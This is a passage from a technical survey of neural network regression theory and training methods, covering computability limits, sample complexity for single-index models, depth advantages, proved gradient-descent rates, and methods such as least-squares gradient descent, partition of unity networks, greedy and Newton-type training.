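The difficulty comes from inexact data. A computer can store numbers such as √2 only approximately, so the algorithm can read any number of digits but never the exact values. Suppose, for example, that the correct reconstruction minimises |x₁| + |x₂| subject to a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, with a₁ and a₂ close to 1. The answer is near (1, 0) if a₁ is larger and near (0, 1) if a₂ is larger. The algorithm must stop after finitely many digits, and if a₁ and a₂ agree in all of them, it gives the same answer in both cases. The two correct answers are about 1.4 apart, so the algorithm is wrong by at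 least 0.7 in one of the cases.

*Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* numerically tests two kinds of network on three classes of problems. The errors stayed near 0.3, 0.003 and 0.000003, or somewhat lower, and never reached the digit of accuracy that the theorem rules out. The paper also gives conditions on the measurements under which an algorithm can compute accurate networks whose error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers.

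The theorem is a weak explanation for plateaus in ordinary regression because it concerns problems whose solutions jump when the data change slightly, and a smooth target has no such jumps. For analytic targets, the practical existence theorems provide a convex training problem that leads to an accurate network.

*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can compute the loss-minimising weights of certain shallow regression networks to arbitrary accuracy. This does not rule out an algorithm that finds an accurate fit, because very different weights can produce nearly the same function.

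### Finding one hidden direction

Gradient descent can also be slow because it has to find the important directions of the input. The simplest case is a single-index model, y = g(v·x) plus noise, where v is an unknown vector of length 1 and the d inputs are independent Gaussian variables. The function g(v·x) is a ridge function, so a shallow network can represent it easily in any dimension. Once training has found v, it only has to fit g, a function of one variable.

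A neuron starts with a random weight vector w of length 1. Its overlap q = w·v with the hidden direction v is typically about 1/√d, or 0.1 for 100 inputs. The function g determines how strongly the data pull w towards v. One measures this by writing g as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin with 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z and are orthogonal for Gaussian inputs. The information exponent p is the degree of the first non-constant term whose coefficient is not zero. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) gives several of the examples in the table below.

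The average product of y and the kth Hermite polynomial of w·x is proportional to q^k. If the terms below degree p are missing, the largest remaining average is proportional to q^p, and its slope, which drives training, is proportional to q^(p−1). With p = 3 and q = 0.1, the slope is a hundredth of what it would be with p = 1.

In online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses one fresh sample, so the number of steps equals the number of samples. With learning rate γ, a step increases the overlap q by about γ · q^(p−1). The step also moves w by about γ√d in a random direction, because a Gaussian input has a length of about √d. Rescaling w to length 1 then reduces q by about γ²d · q, so q grows only if γ is below about q^(p−2)/d. With γ below this limit, doubling q takes at least about q/(γ · q^(p−1)) = d · q^(4−2p) steps. For p above 2, doubling is slowest at the start, where q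 is about 1/√d and the number of steps is about d^(p−1).

| Information exponent p | Example of g(z) | Samples for online SGD | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z, ReLU(z) | d | 100 |
| 2 | z², \|z\| | d | 100 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | 10,000 |
| 4 | z² · exp(−z²) | d³ | 1,000,000 |

The entries leave out constants and logarithms. Gérard Ben Arous and colleagues proved these rates in 2021 for small learning rates and weight vectors kept at length 1. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a matching lower bound for ordinary SGD. It also studies other predictors, including deep networks, and targets with several hidden directions.

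For a fixed p, the requirement grows like a power of d, so this is not a curse of dimensionality in the strict sense, but it can still be far more than necessary. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) notes that smoothing the loss reduces the requirement to d^(p/2), which is the best possible for methods that use only averages of y times a function of x.

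### Getting more out of the same labels

Methods that also use powers of y can need far fewer samples. For example, if y = z³ − 3z, where z = v·x, then the average of y · z is zero, so correlating y with x does not reveal the direction v. But the average of y³ · z is 324. Fitting y³ instead of y therefore lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1, and the number of samples from about d² to about d.

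The generative exponent is the lowest exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) states that for polynomials, it is 2 if g is even and 1 otherwise. About d samples, up to logarithmic factors, are therefore enough for every polynomial g of fixed degree.

Taking two gradient steps on the same sample has an effect similar to transforming the labels by hand. The first step, with learning rate η, moves w by η · y · σ′(w·x) · x. Since x·x is about d, this shifts the neuron's input at that sample by about ηd · y · σ′(w·x). The gradient in the second step then contains terms in y², y³ and higher powers, with factors ηd, (ηd)² and so on.

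These terms are negligible if η is too small. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) calculated how the number of samples needed depends on η in *From Information to Generative Exponent*. When η is large enough, training needs about max(d, d^(p*−1)) samples, where p* is the generative exponent. As η falls, this number rises to d^(p−1), the same as for online SGD. This may also explain why the best known bounds for gradient flow still depend on the information exponent, even though gradient flow reuses all the data at every moment.

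Tsiolis and colleagues also designed a method that uses each sample only once. It takes a large step on the output weight and then a step on the hidden weights, which introduces a term in y². If g² has an information exponent of 1 or 2, as it does when g is z³ − 3z, the method needs only slightly more than d samples.

Strong noise can remove part of the advantage. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that it makes even some targets with a generative exponent of 2 much harder to learn efficiently. All these rates assume Gaussian or similarly symmetric inputs, and real data can give training a better or worse starting point.

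### When a second hidden layer helps

Shallow networks can learn a single hidden direction easily enough that depth adds little. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies hierarchical targets. In its main example, the target projects the d inputs onto √d hidden directions, so 100 inputs give ten directions. It then applies the polynomial z² − 1 + z³ − 3z to each projection, combines the results into a single number h, and returns tanh(h).

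A kernel method, which uses fixed features, needs about d^j samples to fit the part of the target with degree j. A network with one hidden layer can find the √d directions from about d · √d samples, the number of coordinates needed to describe them. It then fits a function of only √d variables, which takes (√d)^j samples for the part of degree j. A network with two hidden layers can also learn h, leaving only a function of one variable to fit.

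| Method | Quadratic part | Cubic part | Degree six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | d² | d³ | d⁶ |
| One hidden layer | d^1.5 | d^1.5 | d³ |
| Two hidden layers | d^1.5 | d^1.5 | d^1.5 |

If d = 100 and the constants are 1, the network with two hidden layers needs 1,000 samples to learn the whole function, while the shallow network needs a million to learn anything beyond the cubic part.

The proof relies on a special training procedure that trains one layer after another on separate data, keeps the first layer's weight vectors at length 1, and takes a single large step on the second layer. This step corrects for correlations between the features. Plain SGD, which lacks this correction, would need about d³ samples for the second layer in this example, which would cancel the advantage in the table. The theorem also requires that tanh and the inner polynomial have information exponents of 1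 and 2. Targets such as the sign of a product of three features violate the general form of this condition.

Dandi and colleagues dropped most of these restrictions in simulations. Networks with two hidden layers, trained layer by layer with ordinary gradient descent, started to learn at about d^1.5 samples and became more accurate than the best possible shallow network. Training all the layers together also reduced the dimension step by step. These results make the mechanism more credible than the proof alone would, although the simulations used fairly low dimensions.

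### Gradient descent with a proved rate

A few theorems bound the error of a network that gradient descent has actually trained. Gentile and Welper proved one for their network with a single input. If the target has s derivatives in the mean-square sense, with s below 1/2, the root-mean-square error after long training is at most a constant times W^(−a), where

a = s(1 − s)/(4(2 − s)).

For s = 0.4, a is 0.0375, while splines achieve an exponent of 0.4. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 300 times as many pieces with splines, but the guarantee for the network requires roughly 10²⁶ times as many neurons. This gap arises partly because the output weights are fixed at ±1/√W, so a single sharp bend takes many neurons. The proof also keeps all the kinks near their random starting positions, so they cannot move to where they would reduce the error most.

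The strongest result for deep networks and noisy samples is in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026) prove there that, for targets with smoothness r, a network trained by gradient descent has an expected mean-square error of at most a constant times n^(−2r/(2r+d)), up to logarithmic factors. This is Stone's optimal rate, and the theorem bounds the approximation, sampling and optimisation errors together.

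The network uses the logistic sigmoid as its activation. Before training, each neuron after the first hidden layer keeps only c randomly chosen connections to the previous layer. All output weights start at zero. The weights between hidden layers start at random values in a fixed interval, and the input weights start at random values in a much wider interval of width proportional to n^(1/(2r+d)) · log n.

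Each training step starts with step size 1/n and halves it until the loss falls by at least half the step size times the squared length of the gradient, or until the step size reaches a lower limit. Training stops when the step sizes add up to 1, so it takes at least n steps.

The width is the main obstacle. The theorem requires c ≥ 4(r + d)² connections per neuron, a depth of L ≥ log₂(r + d), and a width that grows faster than

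n^(8L · c^(L−1) · (d+1) + 10).

For one input and r = 2, the smallest allowed values are c = 36 and L = 2, which give an exponent of 1,162. With 100 samples, each layer would have more than 10²³⁰⁰ neurons. The number of neurons is polynomial in n, as Kohler and colleagues say, but the exponent grows very quickly with d.

The enormous width makes the optimisation easy. The last hidden layer has so many random neurons that it almost certainly contains many copies of every feature needed for a good approximation. Spreading each output weight over all the copies makes each weight tiny, so a good network lies very close to the starting point. Within that short distance, the network is nearly linear in its weights and the loss is nearly convex.

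A second theorem in the same paper replaces d in the rate by k for inputs near a k-dimensional surface. The inputs may lie at a distance of up to

n^(−1/(2r+k)) · (log n)^(−4L−1)

from the surface. For r = 2, k = 3, d = 20 and a million samples, the smallest depth allowed is 5, and this distance is about 10⁻²⁵. At realistic sample sizes, the inputs must therefore lie on the surface for all practical purposes. The starting range of the input weights also depends on r and k, which a user would not normally know.

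Kohler and colleagues tested the method on a function of one variable with 100 to 400 noisy samples, using 2,000 neurons per layer and eight connections per neuron. They chose the range of the input weights and the stopping time on held-out data. At the higher noise level with 100 samples, the median mean-square error was 0.0086, compared with 0.0136 for an ordinary network with three hidden layers and 0.0076 for a smoothing spline. With 400 samples, the errors were 0.0035, 0.0037 and 0.0033, in the same order. The method works reasonably well here, but the test provides little evidence about the theorem, because the network is far too small to satisfy the theorem's conditions and the target function has a jump. The test also doesn't cover high-dimensional inputs.

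These theorems assume independent samples, but measurements taken one after another are often dependent. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, allow dependence that fades exponentially with the time between two samples. A simple example is a series in which each value is the sum of the previous value and fresh Gaussian noise, divided by √2. Under such dependence, the exponent in n is as close as desired to 2r/(2r + d), or to 2r/(2r + k) if the inputs lie exactly on a k-dimensional surface.

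The network in this theorem consists of M small networks side by side, where M must again exceed a certain power of n. A wider network needs smaller steps and more of them, because the step size is constant and proportional to 1/(M^1.5 · log n), while the number of steps is proportional to M^1.5/log n.

In both theorems, the hidden weights stay close to their random starting values, and gradient descent mainly fits the output weights. Kohler and colleagues remark that training the inner weights is "not important" for such results. That holds for smooth targets, where a fixed set of features can already achieve the optimal rate. But on the hierarchical targets of Dandi and colleagues, a method that does not adapt its features can do much worse. According to the paper on dependent data, nobody knows whether gradient descent can match the dimension-free rate of least-squares fits on compositional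 targets without the network size or the number of steps growing exponentially with n.

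## Training methods that bring convergence back

When the hidden layers are fixed, finding the best output weights is a linear least-squares problem, so a computer can solve for them directly instead of taking many gradient descent steps. Several training methods use this fact. Some of them reduce error steadily as networks grow, at least in low dimension, whereas ordinary training does not.

### Solving exactly for the last layer

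Cyr, Gulian and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Training and Initialization of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed least-squares gradient descent, or LSGD, which repeats two steps:

1. Keep the hidden layers fixed and solve the least-squares problem for the output weights.
2. Take one gradient step on the hidden weights, for example with Adam.

Gradient descent can converge faster if the output weights are set to their best values before each step on the hidden weights. Take the loss 5x² − 6xy + 5y², where x stands for the output weights and y for the hidden ones. The best x for a given y is 0.6y. With x set to that value, the slope in y is 6.4y, so a step with learning rate 0.1 multiplies y by 0.36. Ordinary gradient descent with the same learning rate multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.6 per step, so it needs two steps to make the same progress.

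The gain is larger for networks. On the function sin(2πx), LSGD typically reached a loss several orders of magnitude below that of Adam alone after the same number of steps. It worked best with learning rates about ten times as high for ReLU networks and a hundred times as high for tanh networks. LSGD doesn't always reach a lower loss than Adam, because keeping the output weights optimal at every step can prevent training from finding a better minimum.

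The least-squares solve can only combine the functions the hidden layers supply, so neurons that duplicate one another or are zero at every sample point add nothing. Cyr and colleagues therefore also changed the starting weights. For each neuron, their "box initialisation" picks a random point in the box of possible inputs and a random direction, places the ReLU's kink at that point, and scales the neuron so that its largest value in the box is 1. For networks of up to eight layers, the loss after the first solve was two to four orders of magnitude lower than with a standard initialisation. At 16 layers, the hidden functions were constant from the start, and training failed. Residual networks avoid this collapse, and an adapted version of the initialisation worked for them at 128 layers.

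With these residual networks, the error on the sine function fell roughly as 1/width and 1/depth. This is slow, since straight-line interpolation between W points has an error proportional to 1/W². On a function with a jump, only greater width helped, and results varied a lot from run to run. The clearest success was on a transport equation in two variables. Its solution is a moving tent-shaped function, which three ReLU neurons can represent exactly, and LSGD reduced the loss to 10⁻¹⁵.

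LSGD removes the part of the optimisation error that comes from the output weights. The hidden weights can still get stuck, and the sampling error remains. The method requires a squared loss but assumes nothing about the target. The work for each least-squares solve grows as the cube of the width and does not depend directly on the number of inputs d. In timing tests with widths and depths from 4 to 256, LSGD took between 1.33 and 2.08 times as long as Adam for the same number of steps. Cyr and colleagues tested regression only on functions of one variable.

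### Partition of unity networks

Yarotsky's construction blends local polynomials, but ordinary training would have to discover both the blending functions and the polynomials from random weights. Lee and colleagues write both into the formula:

g(x) = φ₁(x) · q₁(x) + … + φ_J(x) · q_J(x).

A network outputs the functions φ₁, …, φ_J, which are nonnegative and sum to 1 at every point, so they divide the input space softly into J parts. Each qⱼ is a polynomial of degree m with its own coefficients. Since g is linear in these coefficients, LSGD applies. A least-squares solve finds the best polynomials for the current parts, and a gradient step then adjusts the parts.

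For smooth targets, Lee and colleagues use Gaussian bumps, divided by their sum:

φⱼ(x) = exp(−|x − cⱼ|²/sⱼ²) / [exp(−|x − c₁|²/s₁²) + … + exp(−|x − c_J|²/s_J²)].

Training adjusts the centres cⱼ and the widths sⱼ. For targets with kinks, the method uses a residual ReLU network ending in a softmax, which exponentiates the outputs and divides them by their sum.

If each φⱼ is zero outside a region of diameter at most h, a blend of Taylor polynomials has an error of at most a constant C times h^(m+1), for the same reason as in Yarotsky's construction. The least-squares fit does at least as well on the samples, which gives

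root-mean-square error on the samples ≤ C · h^(m+1).

The number of inputs d affects how many parts are needed, although it does not appear in this bound. If the inputs fill the cube, J parts have a diameter of about J^(−1/d) at best, which gives the grid rate of J^(−(m+1)/d). If the inputs lie on a k-dimensional surface and the parts cover it evenly, k replaces d in both exponents. Each polynomial still takes d variables, so the number of coefficients per part grows with d.

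| Inputs d | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| 20 | 21 | 231 | 1,771 |
| 32 | 33 | 561 | 6,545 |

With 16 parts and cubic polynomials, 20 inputs call for 28,336 coefficients and at least as many samples to determine them.

The theorem assumes small, evenly spread parts and does not prove that training produces them. It also bounds the error only at the sample points. The theorem does not cover Gaussian bumps, because they are never exactly zero, but Lee and colleagues found that Gaussians trained more consistently than bumps with sharp limits.

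### The test on a cross

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a cross in the plane, the two coordinate axes between −1 and 1. The target is sin(2πx₁) on the horizontal arm and sin(2πx₂) on the vertical one, and the data are 1,001 noise-free points. They used up to 16 parts and polynomials of degree 0 to 4. The error fell as a power of the number of parts, faster for higher degrees, until it levelled off near 10⁻¹⁰. Lee and colleagues suspect that rounding causes this floor, because the least-squares problem becomes ill-conditioned. The error of ordinary networks, with depths of 4 to 20 and widths of 8 to 128, fell briefly and then stalled near 0.01.

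The two kinds of network differed in both formula and training. The partition networks were trained with LSGD for at most 100 passes through the data, and the ordinary networks with Adam for up to 1,000. Without results for ordinary networks trained with LSGD, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the polynomials rather than the optimiser.

The target is also easy to approximate. Because sin 0 = 0, it equals sin(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂) everywhere on the cross. A single polynomial in the odd powers of x₁ and x₂ up to degree 21 fits this sum with error below 10⁻¹⁰ using 22 coefficients, while the largest partition network used 240 polynomial coefficients. The test is therefore good evidence that training can converge to high accuracy, but not that the method improves on classical ones.

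Triangle waves with up to 32 straight pieces, and their squares, are harder for a global polynomial to fit. The partition networks kept the error below 1% on these functions, while ordinary residual networks failed badly. The number of parts in the partition always matched the number of pieces in the wave, a number that a user would not normally know.

Some parts shrank to almost zero everywhere during training. If φⱼ shrinks by some factor, the least-squares solve can enlarge the coefficients of qⱼ by the same factor, so the loss does not prevent this. Lee and colleagues countered the shrinking with a first training phase that penalises large coefficients. On a wave with two pieces, the error then reached 6 × 10⁻⁸ after 12,000 passes of the second phase. But the first phase needed many passes, and they found no settings that gave clean parts on every target.

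### Probabilistic versions in higher dimension

*Probabilistic partition of unity networks* (Trask, Huang and colleagues, 2021) replaced the penalty with a noise model. Each part predicts a value plus Gaussian noise, with a separate noise level for each part, and training maximises the probability of the observed outputs. This sorts the samples into groups with similar outputs. A group may consist of several separate regions, so the method then repeatedly cuts each group in half across its longest direction and fits a polynomial in each piece.

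The error on sin(2πx₁) · sin(2πx₂) fell at about the grid rate for two inputs, with both linear and quadratic polynomials. Trask and colleagues then turned each point (x₁, x₂) into the four inputs (x₁, x₂, x₂², 0). For linear polynomials, the grid rate is 1/J with two inputs and 1/√J with four. The measured error still fell at the two-input rate, so the intrinsic dimension determined the convergence rate.

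The network may contribute little to the convergence. The two-dimensional tests also converged in runs that start from a single part, where the network has nothing to learn and the method relies entirely on repeated halving. Halving the data across its longest direction automatically follows a low-dimensional surface.

*Probabilistic partition of unity networks for high-dimensional regression problems* (Fan, Trask and colleagues, 2022) adds an encoder, a network that compresses the d inputs into a few coordinates. The polynomials take only these coordinates as variables. A cubic polynomial in four coordinates has 35 coefficients, while one in 32 raw inputs would have 6,545.

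Training alternates between two tasks. The first is to calculate the probability that each sample belongs to each part, based on φⱼ and on how well qⱼ fits the sample. The second is to fit each polynomial by least squares, weighting the samples by these probabilities, and take a gradient step on the networks. This replaces one large least-squares problem with J small ones. With 32 parts, solving the small problems takes 1/32 of the work, or about 1/1000 of the time if they all run in parallel.

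In one test, the inputs lay on four randomly oriented rings in a space of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 dimensions, with a sine wave along each ring. The error was similar in every dimension and lower than that of ordinary networks. The 10,000-dimensional case is easier than it sounds, though, because the four planes containing the rings and the line through their centres together span at most nine dimensions.

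The other high-dimensional test used the cost function of a quantum circuit with 6 to 32 adjustable settings as its target. Fan and colleagues trained on 10,000 noise-free values. The error was about a tenth that of random forests and tanh networks of matching size, and it did not grow with d. All inputs came from a random four-dimensional subspace, and the encoder had four output coordinates. Principal component analysis, a standard linear method, could have found this subspace from the inputs alone.

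Both tests kept the model's size fixed, so they do not measure a convergence rate. They support the claim that extra input variables do little harm when the data have few intrinsic dimensions, but they give no reason to expect the same accuracy when the inputs fill all 32 dimensions.

### Adding one neuron at a time

Greedy training builds a shallow network one neuron at a time. The orthogonal greedy algorithm starts from zero and repeatedly computes the residual (the target minus the current network), adds the neuron whose average product with the residual is largest in absolute value, and refits all the output weights by least squares. Fokina and Oseledets used the same idea to grow an accurate network for x².

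This procedure has a proven convergence rate for Barron functions. Suppose f is a weighted sum of neurons with total weight B, where each neuron has a root-mean-square size of at most 1, and let E be the mean square of the residual.

- The least-squares fit leaves a residual that is orthogonal to the current network, so the average product of the residual and f is E.
- Since f has total weight B, at least one neuron has an average product with the residual of at least E/B in absolute value.
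- Adding that neuron lowers the mean-square error by at least (E/B)².

So 1/E grows by at least 1/B² with each neuron, and after W neurons the root-mean-square error is at most B/√W. Barron's random-sampling argument gives the same bound, but this procedure also constructs the network.

Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Optimal Convergence Rates for the Orthogonal Greedy Algorithm*, proved a faster rate. After many steps, combinations of the old neurons come close to most new ones, so a new neuron usually adds only a small remainder that the old ones can't reproduce. If that remainder has size δ, the step lowers the mean-square error by at least (E/B)²/δ², which is more than before. For neurons of the form max(t, 0)^k, the algorithm matches the best exponent for networks with bounded output weights, 1/2 + (2k + 1)/(2d). When they fitted a smooth function of two variables with 100 threshold neurons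 (k = 0), they measured an exponent of 0.717, compared with the predicted 0.75.

The difficulty is finding each neuron. With two inputs, a threshold neuron splits the sample points with a straight line, and Siegel and Xu searched all the splits of 5,000 points. That search is manageable because the number of splits of n points grows like n² for two inputs, but for d inputs it grows like n^d. With eight inputs, the same 5,000 points allow about 2 × 10²⁵ splits.

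An approximate search for each new neuron preserves the convergence rate. In *Randomized Greedy Algorithms for Neural Network Optimization*, Xu and Xu (2024) proved that if every new neuron achieves at least a fraction γ of the largest possible average product, the error bound grows by a factor of only 1/γ. They draw a fresh random list of candidate neurons at each step and take the best one, and with high probability a long enough list keeps the optimal rate. In their experiments, the random lists were orders of magnitude shorter than fixed lists, particularly in higher dimensions. *Orthogonal greedy algorithm for linear operator learning with shallow neural network* (2025) uses random lists for the same reason.

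Random lists do not remove the dependence on dimension. A candidate is certain to achieve half the largest product if its distance from the best neuron is at most √E/(2B). Specifying a direction and an offset takes d numbers, so a random candidate comes this close with probability roughly (√E/(2B))^d. For B = 1, an error of 0.1 and 20 inputs, that is about 10⁻²⁶. This estimate is pessimistic because more distant neurons may also achieve half the largest product. Xu and Xu note that greedy methods with fixed lists have mostly been limited to low dimensions, except for targets with a very special structure, such as sums of one-variable functions.

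Greedy training can also help with the sampling error, but the fast algorithm is not the best one for this. Siegel and Xu give an example in which its total output weight becomes arbitrarily large after three steps, and large weights weaken the sampling bounds. *Greedy Training Algorithms for Neural Networks and Applications to PDEs* (2021) uses a slower algorithm that keeps the total weight below a chosen limit M. At step W, it multiplies the existing network by 1 − 2/W and adds the new neuron with weight 2M/W. The training loss then comes within a constant times 1/W of the lowest value for any Barron function with norm at most M. Because both the optimisation and the sampling error now have bounds, a large remaining error would mean that no such function is close to the target. This still depends on finding the best neuron at each step.

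### Fitting the remaining error in stages

Multistage training applies the same idea to whole networks. Once the first network g₁ stops improving, one computes its residual at the sample points and divides the residual by its typical size ε. A second network g₂ fits the result, and the final approximation is g₁ + ε · g₂. If each stage leaves a relative error of 10⁻³, two stages leave 10⁻⁶. The rescaling also reduces the effect of rounding, because an error of 10⁻⁷ in g₂ changes the sum by only ε · 10⁻⁷.

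This removes optimisation error, as in Wang and Lai's one-variable fit, but Michaud and colleagues found that the gains shrank as the number of inputs rose.

Sample spacing is one likely reason. Because of spectral bias, the residual oscillates faster than the target, so the second network needs larger input weights to fit it, and the samples must be close enough together to capture it. Resolving a wave takes at least two samples per period, so 300 evenly spaced points on an interval can resolve up to 150 periods. A grid with the same spacing in eight dimensions would have 300⁸ points, or about 7 × 10¹⁹. Multistage training therefore requires a target smooth enough for the samples to determine its residual. It also requires nearly noise-free data, since a later stage would otherwise fit the noise.

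### Second-order methods

LSGD solves a least-squares problem for the last layer only, while the Gauss–Newton method solves one for all layers at once, using a linear approximation of the network. Natural gradient descent measures the size of a step by how much the network's output changes, not by how much the weights change. For a squared loss, this gives the same step as Gauss–Newton. Newton's method also includes the curvature of the network, which can make the linear system unstable. Adding a small number γ to the diagonal of the system's matrix helps stabilize it.

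These methods address the patterns of error that gradient descent shrinks slowly. In a model that is linear in its weights, a full Newton step multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue μ by γ/(μ + γ). With γ = 10⁻⁵, a pattern with eigenvalue 0.001 shrinks to a hundredth of its size in one step, whereas gradient descent took about 4,600 steps in the earlier example. Patterns with eigenvalues far below γ still shrink slowly.

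*Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano, 2026) proves a corresponding result for shallow networks with smooth, bounded activations such as tanh. In the infinite-width limit, the training loss falls exponentially fast to zero. If γ is small enough, high frequencies converge about as fast as low ones. With γ = 0, the infinitely wide network would fit the data in a single step. A finite network that is wide enough behaves similarly, with high probability, over a fixed number of steps.

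Second-order training removes optimisation error but cannot make up for missing samples, and the measured accuracies are highest where training points are plentiful. Gauss–Newton relied on tens of thousands of points to reach an error of 6 × 10⁻¹² on the ten-variable Poisson equation. In the 2025 regression tests by Morrow and colleagues, networks trained with Newton steps were still less accurate than polynomials on smooth functions of one variable.

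The computation it requires grows as a power of d rather than exponentially. For a shallow network with W neurons and d inputs, each Newton step solves a system with W(d + 2) unknowns. With 1,000 neurons and 20 inputs, that is 22,000 unknowns and a matrix of 484 million entries, which takes about 3.9 gigabytes in 64-bit arithmetic. A direct solve takes eight times as long when the width doubles. For a network with ten million weights, the full matrix would fill 800 terabytes, so large networks need approximations. When there are fewer samples than weights, Gauss–Newton can instead solve a system with one unknown per sample.

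The theorem by Riedl and colleagues assumes almost nothing about the target because it only concerns the fit at the sample points. If the outputs contain noise, the network also fits the noise. In the infinite-width limit, each weight barely moves, so the hidden neurons keep their random directions. Newton's method then quickly finds the output of a nearly linear model, but does not learn the few important directions that give adaptive networks their advantage on Barron functions.
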